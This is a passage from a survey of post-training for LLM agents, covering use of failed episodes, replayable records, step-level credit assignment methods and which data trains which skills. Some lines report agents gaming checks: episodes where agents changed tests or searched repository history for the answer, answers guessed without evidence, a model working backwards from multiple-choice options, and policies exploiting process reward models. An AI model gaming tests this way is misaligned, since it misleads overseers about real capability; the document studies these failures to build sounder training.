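Developers often discard long successful episodes too. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) kept 38,382 of 155,144 passing episodes, mainly because it removed duplicates and episodes longer than 32,768 tokens. It acknowledges that the longer episodes may contain useful recoveries. *SWE-Master* (2026) makes 3–12 attempts at each issue and drops the issues that the agent always or never solves. Each remaining issue has both successful and failed attempts that could be compared, but the failed ones are also dropped.

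*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) explains why episodes need cleaning. In imitation, every response in an episode becomes a target, so the model is trained on an earlier bad step even if the final patch passes. Training on all nine steps of the repair would teach the model to make the wrong edit as well as to undo it.

*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps faulty steps in the text the model reads but leaves them out of the loss, so the model learns to respond to errors without learning to make them. This raised the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified from 40.2% to 42.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 50.4% to 52.6% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The program that finds faulty steps looks for error messages, such as the one an agent gets when it asks for line 381 of a 380-line file. It deliberately ignores failing tests, which are a normal part of debugging.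 It would therefore miss step 3 of the repair, where the file saved without an error message.

### What a replayable record needs

Li and colleagues, in their primer on post-training data, recommend that developers release episodes that others can replay, instead of only successful transcripts. Their recommendations amount to roughly this list:

| What to record | In the repair example |
|---|---|
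| Initial state | the exact version of the repository and its packages |
| Action format | the available commands and how the model has to write them |
| State changes | the lines that changed in steps 3, 5 and 7 |
| Failures and retries | the failing tests in steps 1 and 4, and the restored file |
| Terminal check | the trainer's tests and their version |
| Surrounding software | the harness, with its version and settings |
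| Budget | the limits on steps, tokens and time |

The harness is the program that builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and manages the history. It can affect results as much as the model does. *Roller* (2026), which describes a system for collecting episodes, cites a benchmark on which GPT-5 solved 33.9% of tasks with one harness and 49.6% with another.

Many existing records lack some of these fields. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) gathered 345,667 records from 21 sources. Of these, 18,294 held a result but no actions, and the researchers couldn't identify the task in another 1,969.

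Even a complete log can differ from the model's input. When a conversation gets long, many harnesses replace its early part with a summary. Suppose the harness summarized steps 1–5 of the repair as "changing reduce.py broke another case". The log would still contain all five steps, but the model would have received only the summary of them when it wrote step 7. A trainer who used the log unchanged would pair step 7 with a prompt the model never received. Roller avoids this by capturing the actual requests where it can and starting a new training example at each summary. It also saves copies of the input files and keeps the harness settings and the container image (a packaged copy of the operating environment) fixed.

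Captured requests can expose other errors. In one test, Roller's developers asked for low reasoning effort, but all three requests the harness sent specified high effort. The agent completed the task, so its result did not reveal the problem.

### A large current collection

In *Open-SWE-Traces*, Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) released 207,489 software episodes in nine programming languages, based on about 20,000 real code changes. Python accounts for 23% of the episodes and Go for almost as many. Two models, one with written reasoning and one without, produced the episodes in two harnesses. Episodes averaged between 58 and 131 model turns, depending on the combination of model and harness.

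Each message has fields for its role (who produced it), its content and any tool calls, and some also have the model's reasoning. The tasks come from a collection that provides a ready-made container for each task, so a developer can restore the starting point and run new attempts.

The final patch resolved the issue in 65,244 episodes, or 31% of the total, although the paper gives a pass rate of about 40.6%. The collection therefore includes many failures, but Ahmad and colleagues removed episodes in which the agent reached the step limit, produced an empty patch, changed the tests, searched the repository's history for the answer or repeatedly misused a tool.

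CoderForge-Preview, which *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes, is larger, with 258,000 episodes on 51,000 issues. About 155,000 passed and 103,000 failed.

### Uses of stored episodes

*Training*, a page in NVIDIA's documentation for training environments, gives two uses for stored episodes. Successful episodes can serve as demonstrations, and a high-scoring and a low-scoring attempt at the same task can form a preference pair for DPO.

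In imitation learning, each of the agent's turns becomes a training example with all earlier turns as context, as *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes. The loss is computed only on the text the agent wrote. If it also covered observations such as test results, the model would learn to write them itself, and Verma warns that such a model invents the environment's replies. The danger is greater for agents than for chat models because most tokens in an episode usually come from the environment.

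**Preference pairs.** The nine-step repair could be the chosen episode, and an episode that ended after step 4 could be the rejected one. The label comes from the terminal check, so it involves no human judgment. It covers the whole episode, so the rejected episode's sensible first step is labeled as rejected too.

In reinforcement learning, the policy makes its own attempts in a live environment, and the terminal check scores them. Another model's stored episodes can't replace these attempts because, as Verma points out, GRPO's probability ratios assume that the policy sampled the tokens itself. The reusable parts of the record are the task, the starting state and the check.

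*SERA* (2026) compares imitation with reinforcement learning for coding agents. A student model that imitates a teacher can rarely do much better than the teacher, a limit that reinforcement learning does not have. But reinforcement learning needs far more complicated software, and a weak model trained this way mostly fails at first and learns slowly from its failures.

Failures are also useful for training an outcome reward model (ORM), which can't learn to tell successes from failures if it is trained only on successes. Tao and colleagues trained an ORM on 5,000 successful and 13,000 unsuccessful episodes. Using it to choose among 16 attempts at each issue raised their smaller model's score from 42.2% to 49.6%.

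### Does keeping failures improve training?

Most of the experiments from 2026 favour keeping something from failed episodes, but they differ in what they keep.

Ahmad and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained some models to imitate only the successful episodes and others to imitate all the episodes, then tested both groups on Python issues (SWE-bench Verified) and on issues in eight other languages (SWE-bench Multilingual).

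| Test | Successes only | All episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, with reasoning | 55.3% | 58.1% |
| Verified, without reasoning | 57.7% | 59.8% |
| Multilingual, with reasoning | 40.5% | 47.6% |
| Multilingual, without reasoning | 49.6% | 57.1% |

They conclude that dropping the failures is counterproductive. But the full collection is about three times as large as the one without failures, so the gain may come from having more examples of ordinary work, such as finding files and running tests, rather than from the failures themselves. A comparison with equal numbers of episodes would separate these two explanations. The result does show that a failed episode can be better than no episode, at least after the worst ones have been removed.

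Tao and colleagues were more selective. They added 4,000 failed episodes in which the agent had found the right file but not the right fix, and their score rose from 41.0% to 42.2%. Here too the training set grew, from 14,100 to 18,100 episodes.

In SERA, an episode's value for training seemed to depend little on its final patch. A teacher model changed a repository and wrote a description of the change, then tried to reproduce the change from the description. The researchers measured how many lines of the first patch reappeared in the second. At each data size, episodes that reproduced all, some or none of the lines were about equally good for training. However, a patch that shares no lines with the first may still be a reasonable change, so the episodes that reproduced none weren't necessarily failures.

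Accurate checks do seem to matter for some tasks, however. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) selected successful command-line episodes either by running validation code or by having GPT-5.1 judge them. Models trained on the code-checked episodes performed better at every dataset size from 1,000 to 8,000 episodes.

*FailForge* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026) draws training data from tasks that success-only filtering discards entirely. The teacher model attempted each of 2,401 software tasks five times and never solved 832 of them. For each of those 832, an agent read the failed attempts and the correct patch, then wrote general advice on how to investigate such a problem. A second model rejected advice that gave away the solution. With this advice, the teacher solved over 26% of the 832 tasks. The researchers removed the advice from the new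 episodes before adding the episodes to the training data.

| Training data for a 4-billion-parameter model | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Successes from the first five attempts | 59.6% |
| Plus successes from five more unaided attempts | 63.0% |
| Plus successes with a hint about the specific task | 63.8% |
| Plus successes with general advice | 66.2% |

All three additions used five more attempts per failed task, so extra sampling explains only about half of the 6.6-point gain. Specific hints rescued more tasks than general advice did but trained a weaker model. This suggests that an episode is more useful for training when the agent had to find the fault itself. The method needs the correct patch, which is available for past bugs but not for new kinds of task. It also trains only on successful attempts, and the failed ones contribute through the advice.

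Liufu and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. When an attempt fails, their system restores the repository to its original state and starts a second attempt with the failed patch and the test output in the prompt. Each attempt keeps its own reward, so a later success doesn't raise the first attempt's reward to 1. To separate the effect of the failure information from the effect of a second attempt, they also trained a version whose second attempts started with only the original task. The last column gives the share of first-attempt failures that a second attempt solved.

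| Training | First attempt | Within two attempts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 36.3% | 11.6% |
| GRPO with separate attempts | 38.9% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Retries without failure information | 40.4% | 47.9% | 12.6% |
| Retries with failure information | 41.7% | 52.8% | 19.0% |

Without this training, models recovered from fewer failures when they were told what had gone wrong. The untrained model recovered from 11.6% of failures with that information and 13.7% when it simply started again. The GRPO model showed the same pattern. Only the model trained on failures did better with the information, at 19.0% compared with 17.0%. However, each result comes from a single training run, and the agents received the benchmark's own test results between attempts, which an agent fixing a new bug wouldn't have.

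*Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026) also found limits to what a model can get from reading about failures. It added written lessons to the model's instructions without changing the model's weights. Lessons based on failed episodes led to the right decision 80.9% of the time, against 76.8% for lessons written without seeing episodes. But they produced no demonstrated improvement in complete conversations.

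*AgentHER* (2026), one of several methods for reusing web agents' failed episodes, keeps the actions and changes the goal. In one example, the task was to list issues that nobody had updated for 30 days, but the agent filtered for recently updated ones and reported that there were no old ones. The same episode could count as a success if the goal were to list recently updated issues. In tests on failed episodes from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the method found an acceptable new goal for 21.5% of the episodes in which the agent had kept repeating an action and 78.4% of the others. The reported average gain was also smaller for the repetitive episodes, at 3.4% compared with 9.5%.

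*RMSWeb* (2026) compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task to find the step where they diverge, and concentrates reinforcement learning on that step. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) starts with only 554 successful WebArena episodes. At each state in these episodes, the model being trained proposes five actions that the expert didn't take. These actions provide some of the alternatives missing from a collection of successes.

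At least one released model learned from failures in a similar way. According to its technical report, *Motif 3* (2026), the developers used a preliminary model to find the decisions that agents tend to get wrong in failed episodes. They then created related situations with corrected actions and trained the final model on those alongside complete episodes.

### Right answers without evidence

A success can also be a poor example if the agent guessed. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027), released in November 2026, tested agents that look for the cause of errors in databases. In one case, a dashboard showed daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table was supplying the previous day's exchange rates. One agent inspected the rates and the payments and traced how they led to the revenue figure. Another named the same table after reading only the dashboard figure and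 a log, so an answer check would pass both agents.

The researchers planted each fault themselves, so they knew which objects connected it to the symptom. They call a correct answer grounded if the agent inspected at least half of those objects. In a test of seven commercial models, on average 18% of a model's correct answers were not grounded.

Error messages seem to cause much of the guessing. All 75 ungrounded correct answers in this test came from cases with an explicit failure, such as an error that named the faulty column. When the data was wrong but nothing had visibly failed, all 105 correct answers were grounded. The measure is imperfect because it counts only one route to each cause, and because an agent can open a table without using what it finds there.

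Kwok and colleagues haven't yet tested this measure as a filter for stored episodes, which would mean training one model on all the correct episodes and another on only the grounded ones. They did use it during live reinforcement learning, by giving correct answers more reward when the agent had inspected more of the evidence. The grounded share of correct answers rose from 83.7% to 94.6%, and accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%. Imitating the reference investigations instead lowered accuracy to 17.1%, and fewer than half of the correct answers were grounded.

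Rewarding only the outcome can make an agent's use of evidence worse. *VeriGraph* (2026) trained a data-analysis agent by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. The agent's overall score fell from 70.4 to 65.4, and its score for supporting claims with evidence fell from 85.3 to 76.5.

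## How is an episode's result credited to single actions?

The simplest method is to give every action in an episode the same advantage, as GRPO does with every token in a written solution. In the nine-step repair, the wrong edit in step 3 would then get as much credit as the correct one in step 7.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at another repair, in which a program passes two arguments to a library function in the wrong order. Every attempt starts by running the tests and getting the same error message, so all four reach the same state. They then diverge:

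| Episode | Action after the error message | What follows | Result | Advantage of every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search the documentation | swap the arguments | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | search the documentation | edit the wrong line | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | open the failing function | swap the arguments | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | rewrite the function | submit with a new bug | 0 | −1 |

Whole-episode credit gives the search +1 in episode 1 and −1 in episode 2, although it was the same action in the same state. Comparing the actions taken at that state instead gives the search 0, because half the episodes with the search succeeded, the same success rate as the whole group. Opening the function gets +1 and rewriting it gets −1, though each of these scores is based on a single episode.

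The +1 and −1 would roughly cancel in training if the two searches were identical word for word, but agents usually write some reasoning before they act, and that reasoning differs between episodes. Whole-episode credit also becomes less informative as episodes get longer. In a failed episode, an agent that makes one bad call in turn 3 and dozens of good ones afterwards gets the same penalty for all of them.

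### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Agents often return to a webpage or room they have already visited. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes GiGPO, a method that uses these repeats. After a group of episodes ends, the trainer collects all the steps that started from the same state. Each step's return is the final reward multiplied by a discount factor once for each remaining step. The trainer subtracts the average return at that state to get the step's advantage, then adds this to the whole-episode advantage.

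Feng and colleagues illustrate this with WebShop, a simulated online store. One agent clicks the second item in the search results, finds that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it successfully. Another agent clicks "next page" on the same results and fails. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the scores might be:

| Action on the results page | Steps left afterwards | Return | Step advantage |
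|---|---|---|---|
| click the first item | 1 | 0.90 | +0.36 |
| click the second item | 3 | 0.73 | +0.19 |
| click "next page" | – | 0 | −0.54 |

The wrong click still gets positive credit because the episode later succeeded, but it gets less than the right one.

GiGPO needs several episodes with the same starting point and a record of the state before each action. It adds almost no computing time. Its main assumption is that two steps with the same observation are in the same situation, which is false if, for example, one agent has already changed a setting that the page doesn't show.

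SALT, from Li and colleagues, merges two steps only if the starting state, the action and the resulting state all match. The state is the last three actions and observations, so the matching partly accounts for history. Merged steps get the average of their whole-episode advantages, and all other steps keep their original advantage. In the four-episode example, both searches get 0, whereas GiGPO would still score each search by the result of its own episode. SALT relies on the assumption that actions found only in successes helped to cause them, so an irrelevant action that happens to occur in one success still gets +1.

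Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Gated-BEPO*, also merge repeated states, but they use the resulting graph to estimate the value of each state:

V(s) = average of (reward + γ · V(next state)) over all steps observed from s

If we ignore the discount γ, the four episodes give the documentation page a value of 0.5, because one of the two episodes that reached it succeeded. The opened function has a value of 1 and the rewritten function 0. The shared state's value is the average over the four steps taken from it, (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. An action's credit is the change in value it produces. Both searches therefore get 0, and swapping the arguments after the search gets +0.5. Editing the wrong line gets −0.5, which moves the blame for episode 2 from the search to that edit.

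Gated-BEPO then passes some of this later credit back to earlier actions, in case their effects were delayed, so the two searches end up with small scores of opposite sign. It uses the resulting step credit only at states from which the episodes went on to at least two different states. At other states there is nothing to compare, so it uses whole-episode credit. It needs the same data as GiGPO and also assumes that matching observations indicate matching states.

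### Estimating progress at each turn

Comparison at shared states doesn't work well if states rarely repeat, as when agents write their own web searches. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, instead measure whether each tool call makes the correct answer easier to predict. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the episode up to a given turn. The trainer then measures the average log-probability that this model gives to the tokens of the reference answer. The gap d is minus that average, plus a small constant, and the credit for a turn is

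log(gap before the turn / gap after the turn)

Suppose a search episode goes like this:

| Turn | Gap afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| start | 4.0 | – |
| search | 4.0 | 0 |
| open a relevant page | 2.0 | +0.69 |
| repeat the search | 2.0 | 0 |
| open a misleading page | 2.5 | −0.22 |

The total credit depends only on the start and the end, as with rewards for changes in a completer's success rate, so useless turns can't raise it. Here the total is log(4.0 / 2.5) = 0.47. But the first search gets no credit, although it produced the link to the relevant page. TRACE therefore averages each turn's credit with that of the next two turns, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. This gives the first search 0.23, but useless turns are no longer strictly prevented from raising the total. The trainer adds the turn credit to the whole-episode advantage.

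The method needs a short reference answer, hidden from the agent, and a record of the episode divided at each tool call. It assumes that the agent has made real progress when the reference answer becomes more predictable. This is reasonable for a question with a one-word answer, but less so for a software repair, which can have many correct patches that look different.

### Scoring an action again once the outcome is known

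People often reassess a decision after seeing how it turned out. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, do something similar with the policy's own probabilities. After an episode ends, the trainer measures how probable the policy found each action, using the typical probability per token so that long actions aren't at a disadvantage. It then adds the final observation to the prompt and measures the same action again. The ratio of the two scores, divided by the episode's average ratio, becomes a weight:

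| Action | Score at the time | Score with the outcome known | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The average ratio here is 1, so the weights are also 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. The trainer sets limits on these weights. RELACE multiplies each action's discounted return by its weight and then compares actions from the same state, much as GiGPO does. Action B has the highest probability in hindsight only because it was already the obvious thing to do, so it's important to use the original score as well.

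RELACE needs the final observation, the policy's exact input at each step and repeated states. It assumes that an action which becomes more plausible in hindsight contributed more to the result. Chakrabarti and Indurthi say that the weights measure relevance, not causal effect. An action might become more probable only because the final observation mentions the same object.

The weights also do little to explain failures, because when the final reward is 0, every weighted return in the episode is 0 whatever the weights are. RELACE can give less credit to an action in a failed episode by comparing it with successes from the same state, but it can't use hindsight to determine which of two actions caused a particular failure.

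### Tracing back from the verified answer

In *ABSeeker*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026) start from the answer and work out what the agent should have found. They give a language model with web access the question and the answer, and it reconstructs the evidence connecting them. For one question with four conditions, whose answer is the skincare brand CeraVe, the model finds six clues, including the ingredient ceramides, the brand's purchase by L'Oréal, and L'Oréal's founder, Eugène Schueller, who graduated in 1904.

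A model then scores every step of an episode against these clues. Each step starts at 1.0, so ordinary exploration has no penalty. Finding or verifying a clue adds 0.8, ruling out a wrong candidate adds 0.4, and wrongly dismissing a clue subtracts 0.8. Submitting the final answer adds or subtracts 1.0. Scores stay between 0 and 2. One failed episode included these steps:

| Step | What the agent did | Score |
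|---|---|---|
| 22 | linked ceramides to CeraVe | 1.8 |
| 35 | verified two more clues | 2.0 (capped) |
| 56 | gave up on CeraVe and returned to a wrong candidate | 0.2 |
| 64 | submitted a wrong answer | 0.0 |

Giving every step the episode's final result would have punished steps 22 and 35 along with the rest. In the 8,500 episodes that Lu and colleagues used for imitation training, nearly 10% of the steps in failed episodes scored above 1.0, and about 4% of the steps in successful episodes scored below 1.0.

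The method needs a verified answer, searchable evidence for it and a capable model to do the scoring. It assumes the reconstructed clues cover the sensible routes to the answer. An agent that takes a different valid route isn't penalized, but it doesn't earn the extra credit. The rubric also gives 0.8 for verifying a clue without requiring the clue to be new, so an agent could earn credit by checking the same fact repeatedly. Episodes got longer under this reward than under ordinary GRPO, but accuracy also rose, so at least some of the extra searching was probably useful.

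### How large are the gains?

ALFWorld, used in many of these experiments, is a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus contain questions that take many searches to answer. The table compares each method with GRPO using whole-episode credit.

| Method | Model | Benchmark | GRPO | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.7% |
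| GiGPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B | WebShop | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| SALT | Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | 81.8% | 85.2% |
| SALT | Qwen2.5-1.5B | WebShop | 72.2% | 74.7% |
| Gated-BEPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| Gated-BEPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B | WebShop | 56.8% | 74.0% |
| RELACE | Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | 77.9% | 96.4% |
| RELACE | Qwen2.5-1.5B | WebShop | 71.4% | 79.4% |
| TRACE | Qwen3-4B | BrowseComp-Plus | 30.0% | 35.6% |
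| ABSeeker | Qwen3.5-4B | BrowseComp | 33.5% | 37.3% |

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes the GiGPO scores from Feng and colleagues' published results. GiGPO also raised a 7-billion-parameter model's ALFWorld score from 77.6% to 90.8%, so the gains aren't limited to the smallest model.

The GRPO column gives a reason not to rank the methods. With the same small Qwen model, GRPO's score varies between papers by 9 points on ALFWorld and by more than 15 on WebShop. Training setup can therefore affect scores as much as the choice of method does. SALT's small gain over a strong baseline may be as impressive as a larger gain over a weak one. The RELACE comparison is less controlled than most because Chakrabarti and Indurthi took their baseline scores from other papers.

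The TRACE model scored 7.2% on BrowseComp-Plus before training and gained 28.4 points from it. Ordinary GRPO accounts for 22.8 of those points, and turn credit accounts for the other 5.6.

### What a log can't establish

An action's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers first released in April, explains when a trainer can measure this effect.

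The reliable way to estimate an action's effect is to save the agent's whole situation before the action, including any hidden state of the environment. The trainer runs the action, restores the saved state and runs an alternative, then lets the same policy finish both attempts under the same check. The average difference in results over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect. In the four-episode example, a trainer could restore the repository to its state after the error message and run 20 attempts that search the documentation and 20 that open the function. If 12 and 16 succeeded, respectively, the estimated effect of searching rather than opening the function would be −0.2.

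That estimate applies only to the policy that finished the attempts. A policy that was better at recovering from a poor start would probably show a smaller difference. Restarting an episode partway through also requires restoring the files, running programs and web pages, which pasting the old conversation into a new session doesn't do.

With only text logs, even the sign of the effect can be impossible to determine. Zhang proves this with a hidden coin flip that decides which action the agent takes. Here is a concrete version. A server has a status light that is red half the time and green half the time, and the log doesn't record it. The agent restarts the server when the light is red and edits a setting when it is green, and it always succeeds. Two different worlds fit that log:

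| Action and light | In the log? | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| restart, red | yes | works | works |
| edit, green | yes | works | works |
| restart, green | no | works | fails |
| edit, red | no | fails | works |

In world 1, restarting always works and editing works half the time, so restarting has an effect of +0.5 compared with editing. In world 2 the effect is −0.5. Both worlds produce the same log, with equal numbers of restarts and edits and no failures, so we could never determine the effect by collecting more logs of the same kind.

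A trainer who runs new episodes and records everything the policy reads has an advantage, because the policy's choice can then depend only on the recorded input and chance. GiGPO loses some of this advantage because it groups steps with the same current observation even if their histories differ. TRACE, RELACE and ABSeeker use model-based scores and don't run the alternative action. Zhang treats such scores as proxies that can still be useful for training, and recommends testing them against restored states.

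### Why an action is harder to mark than a proof step

Step 2 of the Qwen cosine solution is false whatever comes after it, and a reader can tell this from the text alone. The value of an agent's action, however, can depend on what happens next. The wrong edit in the nine-step repair was a mistake, but the agent undid it, and the test it broke pointed toward the other file. A sound action can also fail by chance, for instance when a website times out.

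Zhang distinguishes three cases that look alike in a failed episode. The agent may have had the information it needed and chosen badly, it may have lacked information that no available action could have supplied, or it may have been right to explore even though the search found nothing. Most methods assign credit by results and don't separate these cases.

Labels from sampled continuations, as in Math-Shepherd, are also harder to produce for agents, because each continuation requires restoring the environment and running it again.

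### Learned judges of single actions

Several teams have trained or prompted models to score an agent's actions directly. According to Zhang, AgentPRM learns to predict the final result from each state, using its own prediction for the next state as a training target. This avoids sampling continuations and reportedly needs about an eighth as much data. SWEET-RL gives its judge the reference answer during training, while the agent sees only the normal input. TARL uses a language model to judge each turn and reports a gain of over 6% in pass rate on τ-bench, a test of tool use in conversations.

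In the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), which describes an agent that operates phones, a judge scores single actions on a simple scale, giving +1 to a necessary action, 0 to a harmless but useless one and −1 to one that takes the task off course.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, have the policy diagnose its own episodes:

1. After an episode, the policy lists its errors, giving the type, the step and an exact quotation from that step.
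2. A program rejects any entry whose quotation doesn't match the step.
3. A statistical model compares successes and failures on the same task to estimate how strongly each type of error is associated with failure.
4. The trainer gives the episode a limited penalty and divides it among the faulty steps in proportion to these estimates.

Because the penalties don't depend on an episode's own result, they can differ between episodes even in a group where all failed or all succeeded. Such groups made up 59–64% of all groups in Zhu and colleagues' early ALFWorld runs. FAULT got a usable signal from 95% of groups, compared with 72% for GiGPO and 41% for GRPO.

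Zhu and colleagues also tested whether each method assigned credit to the right step. A separate language model marked the decisive error in each failed episode, and each method ranked the steps by how heavily it penalized them. The score is 1 if the decisive step comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. FAULT averaged 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random ranking 0.266. GiGPO's poor result is surprising because it improves agents considerably. Much of its benefit may come from discounting, which favours quicker successes even when every episode in a group succeeds.

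The reference in this test is a model's judgment. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) instead provides human labels for the steps of tool-using agents, including a neutral label for exploration that doesn't contribute to the result. It found that language models are biased toward calling steps good and have trouble distinguishing neutral exploration from errors. Combining the models' step scores with outcome scores still helped in choosing among several episodes.

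Step labels for agent episodes are rare. *SeekJudge* (2026) notes that AgentRewardBench and OmniGUIRewardBench, two tests of reward models for agents, have none, so they can't show whether a judge of single actions is accurate. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) constructs step labels in two ways. In the first, a model follows a known good episode up to some step and proposes a different action there. This isolates one local error, but the different action may be equally good. In the second, the model attempts the whole task, and another language model looks for the error in each failed attempt. This captures mistakes that build on each other but relies on the second model's judgment.

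*SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores a finished software episode against a written rubric instead of scoring each step. The developers had preferences between episodes but no human step labels, so an episode score fits their data better. The score can rank two failed repairs by how close they came to the fault, but it gives every action in an episode the same credit.

### When step credit hurts

In the TRACE experiments, a version of GiGPO scored lower than ordinary GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus. The scores were 27.7% against 30.0% with the 4-billion-parameter model, and 33.0% against 36.4% with a 30-billion-parameter one. A likely reason is that web searches produce fewer repeated states than a simulated house or shop does.

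Too much of TRACE's own turn credit also lowered accuracy. As Tao and colleagues increased the credit's weight, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 35.6%, then fell to 31.1%. When they credited each turn with progress from too many later turns, accuracy fell to 28.9%, below GRPO's 30.0%. These are single training runs, but the size of the drops suggests that turn credit works best as a supplement to the final result.

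Small errors in the calculation can also lower the score considerably. RELACE reached 79.4% on WebShop. When Chakrabarti and Indurthi applied the hindsight weights to an action but not to the actions it was compared with, the score fell to 60.9%, below the 73.8% they list for GiGPO.

*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that step credit can be unreliable because the results of episodes that pass through the same state depend on later events as well as on the action taken there. In the four-episode example, opening the function got +1 from one success, which could have been luck. AdaStep therefore multiplies step credit by an estimate of how much of the variation in results is due to the action. If later events account for nearly all of the variation, the agent learns mainly from the whole-episode result.

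The granularity-adaptive method, GACA, instead gives step credit more weight when the policy's response was unusually improbable for that episode. This is a rough sign that the agent had a real choice to make. A series of ALFWorld runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model compared different mixtures:

| Credit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole-episode only | 85.9% |
| Step only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mixture | 93.1% |
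| Adaptive mixture | 96.9% |
| Adaptive weights assigned to random steps | 88.5% |

Crediting single steps alone worked no better than crediting the whole episode, but combining the two helped a lot. Assigning the same weights to the wrong steps removed most of that gain. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a run, so small differences mean little.

Episode length also seems to affect which method works best. Zhu and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models with FAULT, GiGPO and GRPO, starting from a checkpoint that had learned to diagnose errors. On ALFWorld, where tasks can take up to 30 steps, FAULT scored 91.0%, GiGPO 80.6% and GRPO 71.6%. On questions that took only a few searches, FAULT scored lowest, at 43.8%, compared with 45.7% for GRPO and 46.5% for GiGPO.

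## What can each kind of data train?

Training can favour one response over another only if their feedback differs. The label on each kind of record depends on a different quality, which makes it suitable for a different goal:

| Goal | Record | What the label depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, taste and judgments of harm | preference pair | which response a person finds better |
| Tasks with a testable result | answer check | whether the result passes |
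| Finding errors in reasoning | first-error label | where the first fault is |
| Using tools and recovering from mistakes | agent episode | the situation that the agent's actions produced |

### Evidence for each match

Liu and colleagues note that preferences suit qualities that no single correct response can capture, including tone, creativity and harmlessness. They suit tone better than harmlessness, though, because a preference pair doesn't show how much is at stake in the choice. Developers who want to prevent rare but serious harm have good reason to collect scores or written criteria as well.

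Skills trained with answer checks can carry over to problems with other forms of answer. Aggarwal and colleagues trained four small models on problems whose answers are matrices, inequalities and similar objects. The training raised the models' average scores on such problems by 7–18%. Scores also rose by 7.5–17.5% on AIME 2024, where the answers are numbers, and by 12–25% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

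A multiple-choice check can reward a different skill from the one a developer wants. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, o3's score fell from 69.1% to 62.9% and Qwen3-235B's from 69.3% to 55.6%. On one question, the Qwen model worked backwards from the options, and it made false assumptions without them. A check on the chosen option would reward working backwards as much as deriving the answer properly.

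Transfer between subjects is less reliable. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which mathematics, code and science benefited broadly from training with checks, while logic, simulation and work with tables improved when the training included those subjects. Training can also worsen qualities that the check leaves out. In several studies the paper reviews, models trained to reason at length became worse at following instructions about format and other constraints.

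First-error labels are the natural data for training a model to review other models' solutions. They have a mixed record as a reward for models that write the solutions, because such models often learn to exploit process reward models.

A model needs practice with a tool to learn to use it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained small models to answer questions by searching. On held-out questions, the untrained model's answers exactly matched the reference answer 9.2% of the time, compared with 35.2% for the best trained model. The 35.2% was the highest point of one run, and another run with the same kind of reward collapsed for about 60 steps. The reward also changed how often the agents called tools. Those that got partial credit for overlap with the reference answer made fewer calls as their reward rose, while those rewarded only for exact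 matches kept calling tools more often.

To learn to recover from failure, a model needs training data that includes failed attempts. In Liufu and colleagues' software experiments, models made good use of the test results from a failed attempt only after training on such attempts.

### How developers combine the records

Most models need several of these abilities, so the order of training matters. In the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) traces how the order has changed. The table adds the Tülu 3 recipe for comparison.

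| Recipe | Order of training after pretraining |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | human demonstrations, then a reward model from human comparisons, then reinforcement learning on its scores |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | example responses, then preference pairs, then answer checks |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | long solutions, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, then imitation of its best responses, then more reinforcement learning |
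| MiMo-V2-Flash and others, 2026 | shared imitation training, then separate specialists, then distillation into one model |

In all four, the model first trains by imitation, which makes early successes more likely once reinforcement learning begins. Lambert calls training on written reasoning crucial to scaling up reinforcement learning.

The 2026 recipe comes from Xiaomi's MiMo team, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also use it. It has three stages:

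1. Developers train one model on examples of good responses and reasoning.
2. They make a copy for each domain and turn each copy into a specialist, with further imitation and then reinforcement learning.
3. A single student model writes its own responses, and the specialists act as teachers, giving it feedback on each token. This is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

Training separate specialists lets each one use the data that suits its domain. A coding specialist can use unit tests and a writing specialist can use preferences, without the two rewards conflicting during reinforcement learning. The final student then learns from the specialists' token probabilities, which contain far more detail than a pass/fail result or a preference.

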